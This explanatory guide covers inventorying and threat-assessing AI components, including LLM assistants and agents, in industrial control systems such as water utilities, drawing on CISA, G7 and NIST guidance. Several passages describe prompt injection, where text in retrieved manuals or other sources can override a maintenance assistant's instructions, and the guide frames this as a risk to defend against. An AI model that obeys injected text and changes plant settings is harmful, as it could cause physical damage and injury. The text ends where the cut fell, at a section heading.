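# AI asset inventory and threat assessment as the first steps in securing AI in critical infrastructure

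## Language models in industrial control systems and the first two steps of securing them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, such as the pumps of a water company or the breakers of a power grid. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process. Operators of these systems have used statistical models and machine learning for years, mostly to forecast and to spot failing equipment. They are now adding large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which generate text in response to text. Some are also trying AI agents, programs that use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through other software.

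Each such addition creates new connections between a plant and whatever the AI can read or change. The first two steps in securing it are to list each AI component and what it can reach, and to work out how an attacker or a malfunction could make that component cause physical harm. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies published on 3 December 2025.

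### One measurement, from sensor to business network

In a tank that supplies a town with drinking water, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends it as an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or breakers. Many times a second, the PLC runs a short program that starts a pump if the level falls below two metres and stops it if the level rises above four. This loop can run without a person or any network beyond the wires to the sensor and the pump.

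The PLC also passes the reading to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. The operator's screen, called the human-machine interface, shows a drawing of the tank with the current level beside it. The operator can watch the level, respond to an alarm, or change the levels at which the pump starts and stops. These commands travel back to the PLC along the same path as the readings. The SCADA system also sends the reading to the historian, the database that stores the plant's measurements over time. A copy of the historian's data then goes to the business network, where planners use it to estimate energy costs and schedule repairs.

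Engineers describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial network into levels. The sensor and the pump are at level 0, the PLC at level 1, the operator's screen at level 2 and the historian at level 3. Business systems are at levels 4 and 5. A wrong value affects equipment more directly at lower levels, but one at the top can still affect the tank, for example if a planner trusts a false maintenance forecast and takes the pump out of service. A path to the process is any route, including through a person's decisions, by which a component's output can change the physical process.

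### Why a fault in OT is different

A security failure in an office network usually leads to lost data, money or working time, but in OT it can also injure people and wreck equipment. CISA and its partners give dams, wastewater treatment, the delivery of chemical agents and vehicle traffic as examples. They use "safety" to mean protection from this physical harm and "security" to mean the protection of information and information systems. A secure system can still be unsafe, since a model that no intruder has tampered with may recommend a pump setting that empties the tank.

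Plants also run continuously. An IT department can disconnect a suspicious office laptop and reinstall its software, but operators can't readily do that to a PLC that controls a town's water supply. They could fall back on running the process by hand, but few are sure they could do so for long. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reported on a survey of 696 practitioners by SANS, a security training and research organization. About a third of them had had an ICS or OT cyber incident in the previous 12 months, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime. Only 15% said that their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The security chiefs in a smaller companion sample were far more confident, and all of them expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of the IT network. The average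 outage reported in Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (2026) was three days, which is longer than the 48 hours in the SANS question. Claroty, which sells industrial security products, surveyed 2,000 business and technology leaders.

Controllers also stay in service for decades, so an operator who adds a language model in 2026 may be connecting it to machines whose designers assumed that no outsider could reach them. CISA and its partners point out that older equipment often lacks standardized data formats, and that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of control work. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 32% of the more than 175 utility decision-makers named legacy infrastructure as an obstacle to adopting AI, compared with 25% across all industries.

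### What an LLM component consists of

An operator installs a language model together with the instructions, data sources, tools and accounts it uses. An LLM component is all of these parts in one deployment.

Suppose the water company sets up a maintenance assistant, and an engineer asks why a pump ran longer than usual last night. The surrounding software combines the question with standing instructions that the company or its supplier wrote in advance, and adds passages from manuals and old work orders. The model generates a reply to this combined text. If the reply requests a tool, such as a query to the copy of the historian, the software runs the query under an account with its own permissions, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This can repeat before the engineer gets an answer. As long as the account can only read data, the assistant can mislead the engineer but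 cannot change anything by itself. Once the account can open work orders or change the levels at which the pump starts, the assistant becomes an AI agent that can act on the plant.

The predictive models that plants have long used are narrower than language models. A typical one takes a fixed set of numbers, such as vibration, temperature and running hours, and returns another number, such as the chance of a breakdown. In a fictional example from the joint guidance, a model for an industrial generator has to detect potential failures 30 days in advance with few false alarms, and the project succeeds if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Engineers can check such a model against the record of past failures.

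An LLM is harder to check. Its input and output can be any text. Its designers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers, some of which may be plausible but false. The model also receives instructions and data as one stream of text. This allows prompt injection, in which someone adds text to the input that makes the model follow their instructions instead of the operator's. CISA and its partners conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

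### Where each kind of AI typically sits

The agencies list AI uses by Purdue level in a table that includes both established and potential applications. They say that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models, mainly predictive ones |
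| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, operator's screens | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
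| 4 and 5, business networks | Corporate IT systems | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

The table is a fair starting point, but the level at which a model runs is a poor guide to what it can affect. The maintenance assistant runs at level 4, yet its advice can lead to a pump being taken out of service. AI can also enter the lower levels without the operator deciding to add it. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They expect vendors to sell more devices whose AI features help engineer and modify control.

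### How far AI has moved toward control

AI of some kind is now common in industrial operations. RCR Wireless (2026) reported on a cross-industry survey by Cisco and Sapio Research of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries. Of these, 61% were running AI in live operations and 20% considered their deployments mature and fully scaled. Among the utilities, Cisco found that 17% had mature deployments, 45% had deployed AI broadly across several sites, 23% were in early deployment in selected areas, and 15% were still exploring or piloting it. In Claroty's survey, 70% of respondents said their organizations use AI in operational environments.

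These numbers need some care because Cisco and Claroty both sell products for the networks in question. Cisco also included only utilities with annual revenues above $100 million, which leaves out the small municipal water systems that have the fewest staff to look after new technology. More importantly, the figures cover AI of every kind. They count a utility with a vibration model from 2015 the same way as one with an LLM agent from 2026, so they don't show how many operators have a language model near a controller.

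Interest in AI also far exceeds its use. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a Takepoint Research survey in which 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function. The survey covers AI that helps to defend plants rather than run them, though a defensive tool that can block traffic can also interrupt a process.

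Most of the evidence on language models and agents in or near the control loop is testimony. Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, wrote early in the year in Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that organizations are starting to move AI from supporting roles into the control loop. He described "serious conversations, and some early deployments" of agentic AI that makes decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining, but gave no count. Dragos sells monitoring for such sites, though its staff also see many of them from the inside. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes software platforms that can go beyond passive monitoring and start corrective actions on their own, but it does not report how many plants have switched those functions on.

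So the December 2025 table probably still describes most plants, but there are a growing number of exceptions, which no one has counted. Commercial pressure is likely to add more. Cisco tells utilities that scaling AI requires moving from human-in-the-loop workflows to machine-to-machine decisions. But the joint guidance, to which Cisco contributed, recommends that operators by default limit AI's active control of OT when no human is in the loop.

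### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Federal Bureau of Investigation collaborated on it, as did the national cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security and network vendors contributed. The document covers machine learning, LLMs and AI agents, and the agencies say operators may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation.

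It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks (the agencies list these, from prompt injection to models that lose accuracy over time), the secure development of AI systems and the training of staff.
2. Consider the use of AI in the OT domain, which means asking whether the plant has a business case for it at all, protecting OT data and questioning vendors about the AI in their products.
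3. Establish governance and assurance frameworks, with clear responsibilities, testing and attention to regulation.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor the AI and the process can carry on when the AI fails. The document's own introduction words this one as embedding "safety and security practices".

In its press release, NSA (2025) condensed the advice further, saying that operators should add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, push data out of OT to a separate AI system where appropriate, and keep a human in critical decisions. The agencies state that all actions under the guidance are voluntary, so any legal duty has to come from elsewhere.

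The guidance takes its definition of AI from a US statute. Since President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies such as NIST, the national standards institute, have been adopting the term "super intelligence" (SI) for what that statute already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The new name therefore doesn't imply a higher level of capability.

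### Inventory, threat assessment and the controls they inform

An AI asset inventory is an up-to-date list of an operator's AI components and what each one depends on, connects to and can change. The entry for the maintenance assistant would include the model and its supplier, the copy of the historian, and the account the assistant uses to open work orders.

A threat assessment is a structured judgement of who or what could make a component cause harm, how, and with what consequences. For the same assistant, one entry might trace how a false passage in a pump manual leads to a bad recommendation, then a work order, and finally an empty tank.

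Segmentation means dividing a network into zones, which are groups of assets with the same security needs, and restricting traffic between them to controlled connections called conduits. The water company could put its PLCs in one zone and the copy of the historian in another, and let data flow only from the first zone to the second. Access control means deciding which people, programs and devices may read or change what. Here, the company would decide whether the assistant's account may write to anything.

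The joint guidance spreads these measures across three principles. CISA and its partners mention segmentation and access control under the first, as part of secure deployment. They advise on modelling AI-specific attacks under the third, and call for an inventory of AI components, and of other components that rely on them, under the fourth. The agencies do not say in what order to carry out the measures, and an operator who reads the document from front to back will reach the controls well before the instruction to take inventory.

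## What counts as an AI asset and what each inventory record contains

Before an operator lists its AI components, it has to decide what each entry represents. Staff will later assess threats entry by entry, so a poor choice will affect every later step.

### One record per deployment

Suppose the water company pays for one commercial language model and uses it in three tools. The first is a maintenance assistant that reads manuals and a copy of the historian, and can open work orders. The second summarizes the night's alarms for the morning shift in the control room. The third answers customers' questions about their bills. Staff may call all three "the chatbot", but a single inventory entry under that name would wrongly describe one system that reads alarms, opens work orders and talks to the public. An assessor might spend days on how a customer could open a work order through the billing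 tool, which cannot open them. Worse, the assessor might look only at the billing tool, find it harmless and approve all three.

An inventory that lists every model file separately is too fine-grained. The maintenance assistant may use one model to write replies, a smaller one to find relevant passages in the manuals and another to screen out unsafe answers. That makes three entries for one tool, and none of them shows how the tool could cause harm, because a model file can't read the historian or open a work order by itself. If the supplier hosts the model, the company has no file to list.

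An AI asset is one deployment of one or more trained models that an operator's staff or equipment uses, whoever supplies the software and wherever it runs. A model is "trained" if its parameters come from data rather than being set by hand by an engineer. A deployment includes the models set up for one purpose and the particular instructions, data, tools and accounts they use, because an assessor needs to see all of these together. For a language model, the deployment is the LLM component.

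Two installations need separate records if they differ in what they can read, what they can change, who acts on their output or what a wrong output would do. Forty identical pump controllers with the same built-in model can share one record that lists all forty asset numbers, but if one of them doses chlorine, it needs its own record.

Models, data sources and accounts that several deployments share should have their own records, linked from each deployment's record. If the supplier withdraws a model version, the company can then look up all three tools that use it. If an intruder alters the copy of the historian, the company can follow the links to every tool that reads it. If these details were copied into each deployment's record instead, someone would eventually update one copy and forget the others. For a small utility, a spreadsheet with one sheet each for deployments, models, data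 sources and accounts is enough.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a supplier's structured list of the components in a piece of software. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 partner organizations co-authored, suppliers should list each instance of a component separately if its details differ. They can link to separate lists for subcomponents instead of repeating them.

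### Hard cases

Official definitions of AI do little to settle which systems belong in the inventory. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave the term undefined in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft on managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. Their examples include language models, regression, fuzzy logic, expert systems and search engines. That breadth suits a document meant for restaurants and insurers as well as power grids, but a treatment plant that applied it literally would have to list every regression trend line in its spreadsheets.

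For conventional statistical models, a better test is whether the model's output can affect the industrial process. A vibration model whose forecasts planners act on belongs in the inventory, though it has no instructions or tools to record. A regression that an analyst uses once a year for the energy budget can stay out. A fixed rule, such as starting a pump when the water falls below two metres, can also stay out because an engineer can read it and predict what it will do. Expert systems with hand-written rules belong in the ordinary OT inventory for the same reason, even though Megas and colleagues count them as AI.

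AI that a vendor has built into a controller is an asset even if the operator never meant to buy it, and a firmware update can change how it behaves. The controller should already have an entry in the OT inventory, so the AI record can link to it. AI features the operator has switched off also need a record, since a technician or an update may switch them on again. Megas and colleagues warn that embedded AI isn't always easy to identify, especially in purchased systems. If the vendor doesn't answer questions about it, staff should write "unknown" and the date they asked.

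A cloud assistant that receives exported plant data needs an inventory record, even if a supplier owns every part of it. When the data leaves through a one-way connection, no command can return over the network, but the assistant can still affect the process if a planner reads its advice and reschedules a pump. The exported measurements and maintenance records can also show an attacker how the plant works and where it is weak.

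Staff use of public chatbots fits the deployment rule less neatly, because nobody at the company set anything up. The company should keep one record for each purpose for which staff put plant data into a public service or use its output at the plant. Listing every employee's account would be impractical, and most uses, such as rewording an email, have nothing to do with the plant. But when an engineer pastes PLC code into a chatbot and loads the corrected version onto the controller, the chatbot's output affects the physical process almost directly. The company should record such a use as soon as a staff survey or network log reveals it, even if company policy forbids it.

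A system that relies on an AI output is not an AI asset unless it contains a trained model. The work-order system stays in the ordinary inventory, but the maintenance assistant's record should link to it. Staff should trace these links through to the physical equipment. A demand forecast may feed a pumping schedule, which determines when the pumps run. If the record ended at the schedule, someone assessing the forecast might not notice that a bad one can empty a tank.

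### The OT inventory guide of August 2025

Operators can build the AI inventory on the one that they should already have for their other equipment. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) is the most relevant official guide. Eight other agencies co-authored it, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, and several water and power utilities contributed. It is voluntary and has five steps:

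1. Define the scope and objectives. The operator decides who is responsible, which sites and systems to cover and what counts as an asset.
2. Identify assets and collect their attributes. Staff inspect the site in person, survey the network and fill in fields that describe each asset.
3. Create a taxonomy. Staff classify the assets and map how they communicate and depend on each other.
4. Manage and collect data. The operator adds information from sources such as vendor manuals and maintenance records, and keeps it all in a secure central database.
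5. Implement life cycle management. The operator sets policies for every stage from purchase to disposal, and updates the inventory whenever a device enters or leaves the system, even during an emergency change.

For the second step, CISA and its partners recommend 32 fields and rate 14 of them as high priority. Six of these identify the asset: its number, role or type, manufacturer, model, physical location and criticality. Five describe its place on the network: the hostname, IP address, MAC address (which identifies a network card), communication protocols, and ports and services. The other three are the operating system, the user accounts and how the operator collects the asset's logs. The agencies warn that a list of ports and services is "extremely time consuming to develop and maintain" and suggest starting with assets that communicate beyond the OT perimeter, which is also a sensible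 place to start with AI.

In the taxonomy step, operators can classify assets by function or by criticality, which is their importance to operations, safety and the organization's mission. In an exercise with oil and gas companies, CISA used three levels of criticality. High-criticality assets should have the strictest protection, such as segmentation and role-based access control. Medium-criticality assets should have robust monitoring and regular updates, and low-criticality assets need only basic measures. Classifying assets by function, such as control, communication, monitoring or maintenance, makes it easier to see how they depend on each other.

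An AI inventory can use both classifications, but an AI asset's criticality should depend on what its output can reach, not on the server where it runs. Megas and colleagues also expect operators will need new classifications for AI systems but don't propose any.

None of the 32 fields is specific to AI. The "Model" field is for the equipment model, such as a controller's catalogue number, so an operator who keeps AI records in the same database should add a separate field called "AI model". For the maintenance assistant, the high-priority fields would mostly hold a server's address, operating system and protocols. Staff could use them to find the server and look up its known flaws, but not to learn that it runs a language model or can open work orders.

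The user accounts field comes closest to what an assessor needs, but CISA and its partners recommend it for identifying which account is likely to be most active on an asset and whether many people use it. That covers the engineers who log in to the assistant, but not the account the assistant uses to log in to the work-order system, which determines what the assistant can change.

### The fields that an AI record adds

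Someone has to fill in every field and keep it current, so each one should help the operator make a decision.

Each record should name the **model, version and host**. Models differ in how often they make errors, and a new version may answer the same question differently, so staff need to know which version they are running to decide whether to repeat their tests before accepting an update. Some suppliers keep the same general model name when they switch to a newer version, so the record should also state whether the version is fixed. The host may be the device itself, a server at the plant or a supplier's cloud. This affects whether the operator can allow plant data to go there and whether the tool will still work if the internet connection fails.

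**System instructions and retrieval sources.** Staff should record where the current system instructions are kept and who may edit them. They should also record who can add or change text in each source the software draws on, because prompt injection can come from any of them. If the record shows that outside contractors can upload pump manuals, for example, the operator may decide to have an engineer check each upload first.

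**Tools and write permissions.** The record should cover everything the software can technically do, even if its instructions forbid it. Telling an assistant not to change pump levels doesn't remove its ability to change them, and a prompt injection may override the instruction. For each tool, staff should note which system it reaches, whether it can read or write, and any limit that the receiving system enforces, such as a maximum pump speed. The operator can then decide which tools to remove, which to make read-only, and which should require a person's approval.

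**Accounts and credentials.** Tools act through accounts, which often allow more than the tools need. The assistant's tool might be able only to open work orders while its account can also delete them, and an attacker who steals the password can use the account without going through the assistant. A list of accounts lets the operator decide which permissions to remove now and which accounts to disable in an incident. The record should give the location of each password or key but never contain the secret itself. It should also list anyone who shares the account, since the logs then can't show whether a person or the AI acted.

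Each inventory record states the direction of every data flow, because "connected to the historian" could mean that the assistant receives data, sends it, or both. If data only has to leave the plant, the operator can install hardware that physically limits traffic to one direction. If the assistant also has to send something back, that hardware won't work, and the operator has to decide whether the benefit justifies a return path.

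Each inventory record should give the role of the person who acts on the AI's output, the time they have to decide, and the independent information they can check. The infrastructure operator needs all three to decide whether that person counts as a safeguard. A planner who has two days and can look at a pump's own vibration readings has a good chance of catching a bad recommendation, but a night-shift worker with thirty seconds and only the AI's summary probably does not. If another program acts on the output without waiting for anyone, the record should name that program.

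Each inventory record lists the systems that depend on the AI asset's output. Staff need this list to decide which systems to stop and whom to warn when an output turns out to be wrong, and to plan the order in which to restart them.

The **fallback** is how staff do the work if the component is switched off. Without the maintenance assistant, engineers can read the manuals themselves. For a model that schedules pumps, the fallback might be last week's timetable or manual control, and staff need to know how long they can run the pumps that way. The record should also give the date staff last tried the fallback, so that during an attack the operator can decide whether it is safe to disconnect the AI.

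**Owner.** CISA and its partners rate an OT asset's owner and software version as medium-priority fields, but both should rank higher for AI. IT may have bought the tool, engineers may use it and a supplier may run it, so each can easily assume that someone else reviews the updates. One person or role should have the authority to accept the risk and switch the component off.

### How the official lists compare

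An AI bill of materials is a supplier's structured list of the models, datasets, software and services inside an AI product. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries work with the European Commission, published voluntary minimum elements for such a list. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's announcement, describes the benefit as faster responses to vulnerabilities and security breaches. The 50 elements fall into seven clusters:

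- Metadata (10 elements) describes the list itself, including who made it, when and with what tool.
- System level properties (9) include the system's components, the data flows between them, what the system does with data and its intended application.
- Models (13) covers the name, version, producer, training and known limitations of each model. It also includes a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
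- Dataset properties (10) include the origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data.
- Infrastructure (2) covers the software and hardware that the system needs to run.
- Security properties (4) are the protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities.
- Key performance indicators (2) cover security metrics and operational measures such as uptime.

Much of this helps an operator fill in the model, version and host. The data usage element can also show whether the supplier uses plant data to improve its models. However, no element covers the system instructions, and suppliers list the tools a system uses but don't have to list each tool's permissions.

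The G7 agencies also considered including an element for a system's level of autonomy. They recognized that it could help assess the impact of a compromise, particularly for AI agents, but left it out and noted that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. The omission is a serious gap for a plant, where whether a system recommends a pump setting or applies it matters more than how many parameters its model has. Operators have to work out the level of autonomy from the system's tools, its permissions and the people who act on its output.

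The general SBOM minimum elements of July 2026 apply to all software, including AI, and consist of 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about the components. CISA and its partners added no AI-specific fields and refer readers to the G7 document, but they set out some practices that are just as useful for AI. Suppliers should issue a new SBOM with every new version and state whether any missing information is unknown to them or withheld. An operator can use the same distinction, because not knowing a model's origin is a different problem from refusing to disclose it.

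Cloud services are harder to cover because the supplier and the customer share responsibility for security, and the software may change so often that issuing a new list for every change would overwhelm both. CISA and its partners suggest that automated access to the latest list may help, but leave further rules to future work. Since many language models run in a supplier's cloud, operators can't assume that the list they received at purchase still describes what they are using.

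The NIST draft by Megas and colleagues covers the organization that uses AI as well as the product. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of security outcomes, to three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each purpose. Under asset management, for securing AI systems, it assigns priority 1 to maps of network data flows, data inventories and life-cycle asset management, priority 2 to software inventories and priority 3 to hardware inventories.

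Their most useful guidance for an AI inventory is to include "AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data", together with their integrations and permissions. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) This guidance appears under AI for defence, while the same entry's guidance under securing AI systems is mostly to apply standard cybersecurity practices. Operators should apply the inventory guidance to all of their AI assets, not only those used for defence, because a stolen key to the maintenance assistant is at least as dangerous to the plant as a stolen key to a threat detector.

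For the entry on data flows, Megas and colleagues recommend separating network traffic into four groups: traffic from people inside the organization, from ordinary automated processes, from AI tools, and from outside. An operator who does this can tell whether a request to the historian came from the assistant or from a scheduled backup.

The draft may still change considerably. NIST planned to release a fuller version in 2026. It scheduled working sessions on its contents for 28 April and on usability for 12 May (NIST, 2026). NIST's project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", and no later draft seems to have appeared.

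The table shows where each document comes closest to the added fields. For the NIST draft, it covers only the asset-management entries.

| Added field | CISA, OT inventory guide | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, AI elements | CISA, general SBOM elements | Megas and colleagues, NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version, host | Software version; location of equipment | Model name, version, producer and hash; infrastructure | Component name, version, producer and hash | AI models |
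| Instructions, retrieval sources | None | Databases and datasets, but not instructions | Configuration files, if the supplier includes them | Data and its origin |
| Tools, write permissions | Ports and services | Tools, but not their permissions | None | Integrations and permissions |
| Accounts, credentials | Accounts of the asset's users | General access controls | None | Keys |
| Direction of data flows | Protocols; communication pathways | Data flow from source to destination | None | Network data flows, with AI traffic as a separate group |
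| Who acts on the output | Roles of people who work with the asset | Link to documents on how the system affects decisions | None | None |
| Dependent systems | Process dependencies | Only components inside the product | Only components inside the software | Integrations |
| Fallback | Backup type and frequency | None | None | None |
| Owner | Department or owner | Producer only | Producer only | None |

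### What a supplier's list cannot tell an operator

Suppose two water companies buy the same maintenance assistant and receive the same accurate AI bill of materials. One gives the assistant an account that can only read old work orders, while the other lets it change the levels at which the pumps start. The second company faces a physical risk that the first does not, but the bill of materials does not show it.

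A supplier can't fix this by adding more detail about the product, because it usually doesn't know what permissions the customer's IT department granted, which manuals the engineers added or whether anyone checks the advice before acting on it. An integrator may have rewritten the instructions during installation. The customer may also connect a new tool six months later, and the supplier would have no reason to issue a new list because the product itself hasn't changed.

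Operators also have limited means of checking what the supplier wrote. A digital signature can confirm who issued an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but the list can still be wrong or incomplete. CISA and its partners do not include accuracy and completeness checks in the minimum elements, though they mention that some tools can detect unlisted components by analysing the software. Such tools are of little help with a hosted model, because the operator has no file to analyse.

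The G7 agencies write that an AI bill of materials is not sufficient on its own, and recommend connecting it to vulnerability scanning tools and security advisories. An operator could then learn quickly that a component of the maintenance assistant has a flaw. To judge whether the flaw is an inconvenience or a reason to disconnect the assistant immediately, the operator needs the inventory fields that only it can fill in.

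Operators should still ask for the list, because they have no other practical way to find out where a model's training data came from or which smaller models a product contains. A supplier that can't name its components also may not notice when one of them needs a repair. The operator's record of the model should link to the list so that staff don't have to copy 50 elements into the inventory.

### Essential and optional fields

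A field is essential if the operator needs it to trace a path from the asset to the process or to act during an incident. A field can temporarily read "unknown" if the owner has a deadline for replacing it. Some assets, such as the billing tool, have no path to the process, no plant data and no account on a plant system. Their records need only the name, purpose, owner, model and host, plus a note of who confirmed that the asset has none of these connections.

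| Field | What to write | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name and purpose | One deployment and what staff use it for | Essential |
| Owner | Role with authority to accept the risk and switch it off | Essential |
| AI model, version and host | Supplier, version, whether the version is fixed, and where it runs | Essential |
| Linked OT assets | Asset numbers of the devices that contain the AI | Essential for built-in AI |
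| System instructions | Location of the current text and who may edit it | Essential for LLM components |
| Data and retrieval sources | Each source and who can add to it or change it | Essential |
| Tools and write permissions | Systems reached, read or write, and enforced limits | Essential if it has tools |
| Accounts and credentials | Account names, permissions and where the secrets are kept | Essential if it uses accounts |
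| Data flows | Source, destination and direction of each | Essential |
| Who acts on the output | Role or program, time to decide and independent checks | Essential |
| Dependent systems | Every link as far as the physical equipment | Essential |
| Criticality | Level according to what the output can reach | Essential |
| Fallback | Method, how long it can last and date of the last test | Essential |
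| Last review | Date and reviewer | Essential |
| Supplier's AI bill of materials | Link to the list for the current version | Optional, but worth requesting |
| Model hash | Value and the algorithm used | Optional; useful if the operator hosts the model |
| Training data | Origin and sensitivity | Optional; essential if the operator trains the model |
| Performance measures | Accuracy on the plant's own data, uptime and delay | Optional; essential if software acts on the output directly |
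| Architecture and size | Type of model and number of parameters | Optional |
| Licence | Terms for the model and datasets | Optional |

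## Finding the AI components and keeping the inventory current

An operator can record only the AI components it knows about, and AI reaches a plant through purchases, software updates, contractors and employees' own phones. No single search covers all of these. It makes sense to search paperwork first and the network last, because reading paperwork takes little effort, disturbs no equipment and provides names to look for later.

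Many organizations lack the general asset inventory that their AI records should link to. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which only 42% of 620 IT and cybersecurity practitioners said their organization had an asset inventory program. An operator without one can list its AI first, since it probably has far fewer AI deployments than devices.

### Purchase records and contracts

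Invoices, subscriptions, support contracts and agreements with integrators (the firms that assemble and install control systems) show which AI tools the company has paid for, from whom and since when. Suppliers often sell AI under names such as "advisor" or "predictive analytics", so staff have to read the product descriptions as well as search for "AI". They should also check the security budget, because a plant with no AI in its pumping system may still have some in the software that monitors its network. In the survey that Nozomi Networks published, 33.8% of respondents reported using AI for OT threat detection and 31.5% for network monitoring.

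Reviewing purchase records takes staff time but no access to the plant. In the OT inventory guide, CISA and its partners advise operators to weigh the cost of each extra source, such as old maintenance records, against what it adds. For language models, contracts signed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 are the place to start. Purchase records don't cover free chatbots, trial accounts or anything a vendor added after the sale, but employees' expense claims may show some subscriptions that bypassed the purchasing department.

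### Questions to vendors

The purchase records give the operator a list of suppliers to question. In the joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partners tell operators to demand the following from OT vendors:

- Contracts that oblige the vendor to give explicit details of a product's AI features and what they do.
- An SBOM, and information on where the models come from and where the vendor hosts them.
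- A data-use policy that covers where plant data goes, how the vendor stores and encrypts it, and whether the vendor may train models on it.
- An answer on whether the product can run on the operator's premises, or at least without a permanent connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud.
- Terms for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control of the switch.
- A warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual notices about software vulnerabilities.

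Asking takes little effort, but the answers may take months, and some vendors won't know what their own suppliers have built in. Operators also have limited bargaining power. In the SANS survey that Zorz reported, 58% of respondents said they would be down within a year if their primary automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% could operate indefinitely. A small water company can't credibly threaten to leave such a vendor, so it should make these demands when about to sign or renew a contract.

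Older products are harder still because vendors rarely have an SBOM for them, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), a guide by five US departments and agencies. (Zero trust means checking every access request, no matter where on the network it comes from.) The agencies suggest judging the vendor instead, for example by how it handles vulnerabilities and by the SBOMs it supplies for newer products.

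### AI that arrives with an update

Suppose the water company's SCADA supplier releases a new software version that fixes a security flaw and adds an AI tool that summarizes alarms. When a technician installs it for the fix, the company also gets a language model in its control room without having bought one.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners including CISA address part of this problem in *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* (September 2025), which asks vendors to label each update as a bug fix, a security fix or a "feature update" that adds new functions. Operators can treat every feature update as a possible new AI asset. Staff should read the release notes, ask the vendor about AI, and install the update on a test system first to compare its settings and outside connections with the old version's.

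Labels help less when one update contains both a security fix and a new AI feature. Leaving the flaw unpatched is rarely a good choice, so the operator should usually install the update, switch the feature off and record it in the inventory. This only works if the vendor has provided a switch, which is a good reason to require one in the contract.

### Interviews and unapproved AI use

Interviews can uncover things that engineers and operators know about a plant but nobody has written down. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Interviews are also the best way to learn who acts on an AI's output and what they check first. However, interviews take several hours from the people a plant can least spare.

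Their main weakness is that people may hide what they do. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that about two-thirds of office workers in one survey admitted to secretly using AI tools their employer had banned. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring cloud services, found that across industries, 47% of people who use generative AI at work use personal AI apps.

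Nimish (2025) reported in *Netskope* in November that 94% of manufacturing organizations had detected generative AI applications among their workforce. The gap between unapproved and approved use in the sector had narrowed to within 10 percentage points, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Authorized AI Usage in Manufacturing Sector on the Rise*. But Occupational Health & Safety's *Unsanctioned AI Use Rising Among Global EHS Teams* (2026) reported in April that 95% of 2,000 senior environment, health and safety leaders surveyed in North America and Europe said employees were using unapproved AI tools. Cority, which sells software in that field, ran the survey, and a leader who knew of one such employee counted the same as one who knew of hundreds.

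None of these figures covers control-room operators or the engineers who program controllers separately, so it is unclear how often someone pastes PLC code into a public chatbot. An infrastructure operator would still be unwise to assume that it never happens. Interviewers will learn more if managers promise not to punish anyone for past use. They should also ask about tasks rather than tools, because "How did you write the last change to the pump program?" is more likely to get a useful answer than "Do you use AI?"

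### Physical inspection

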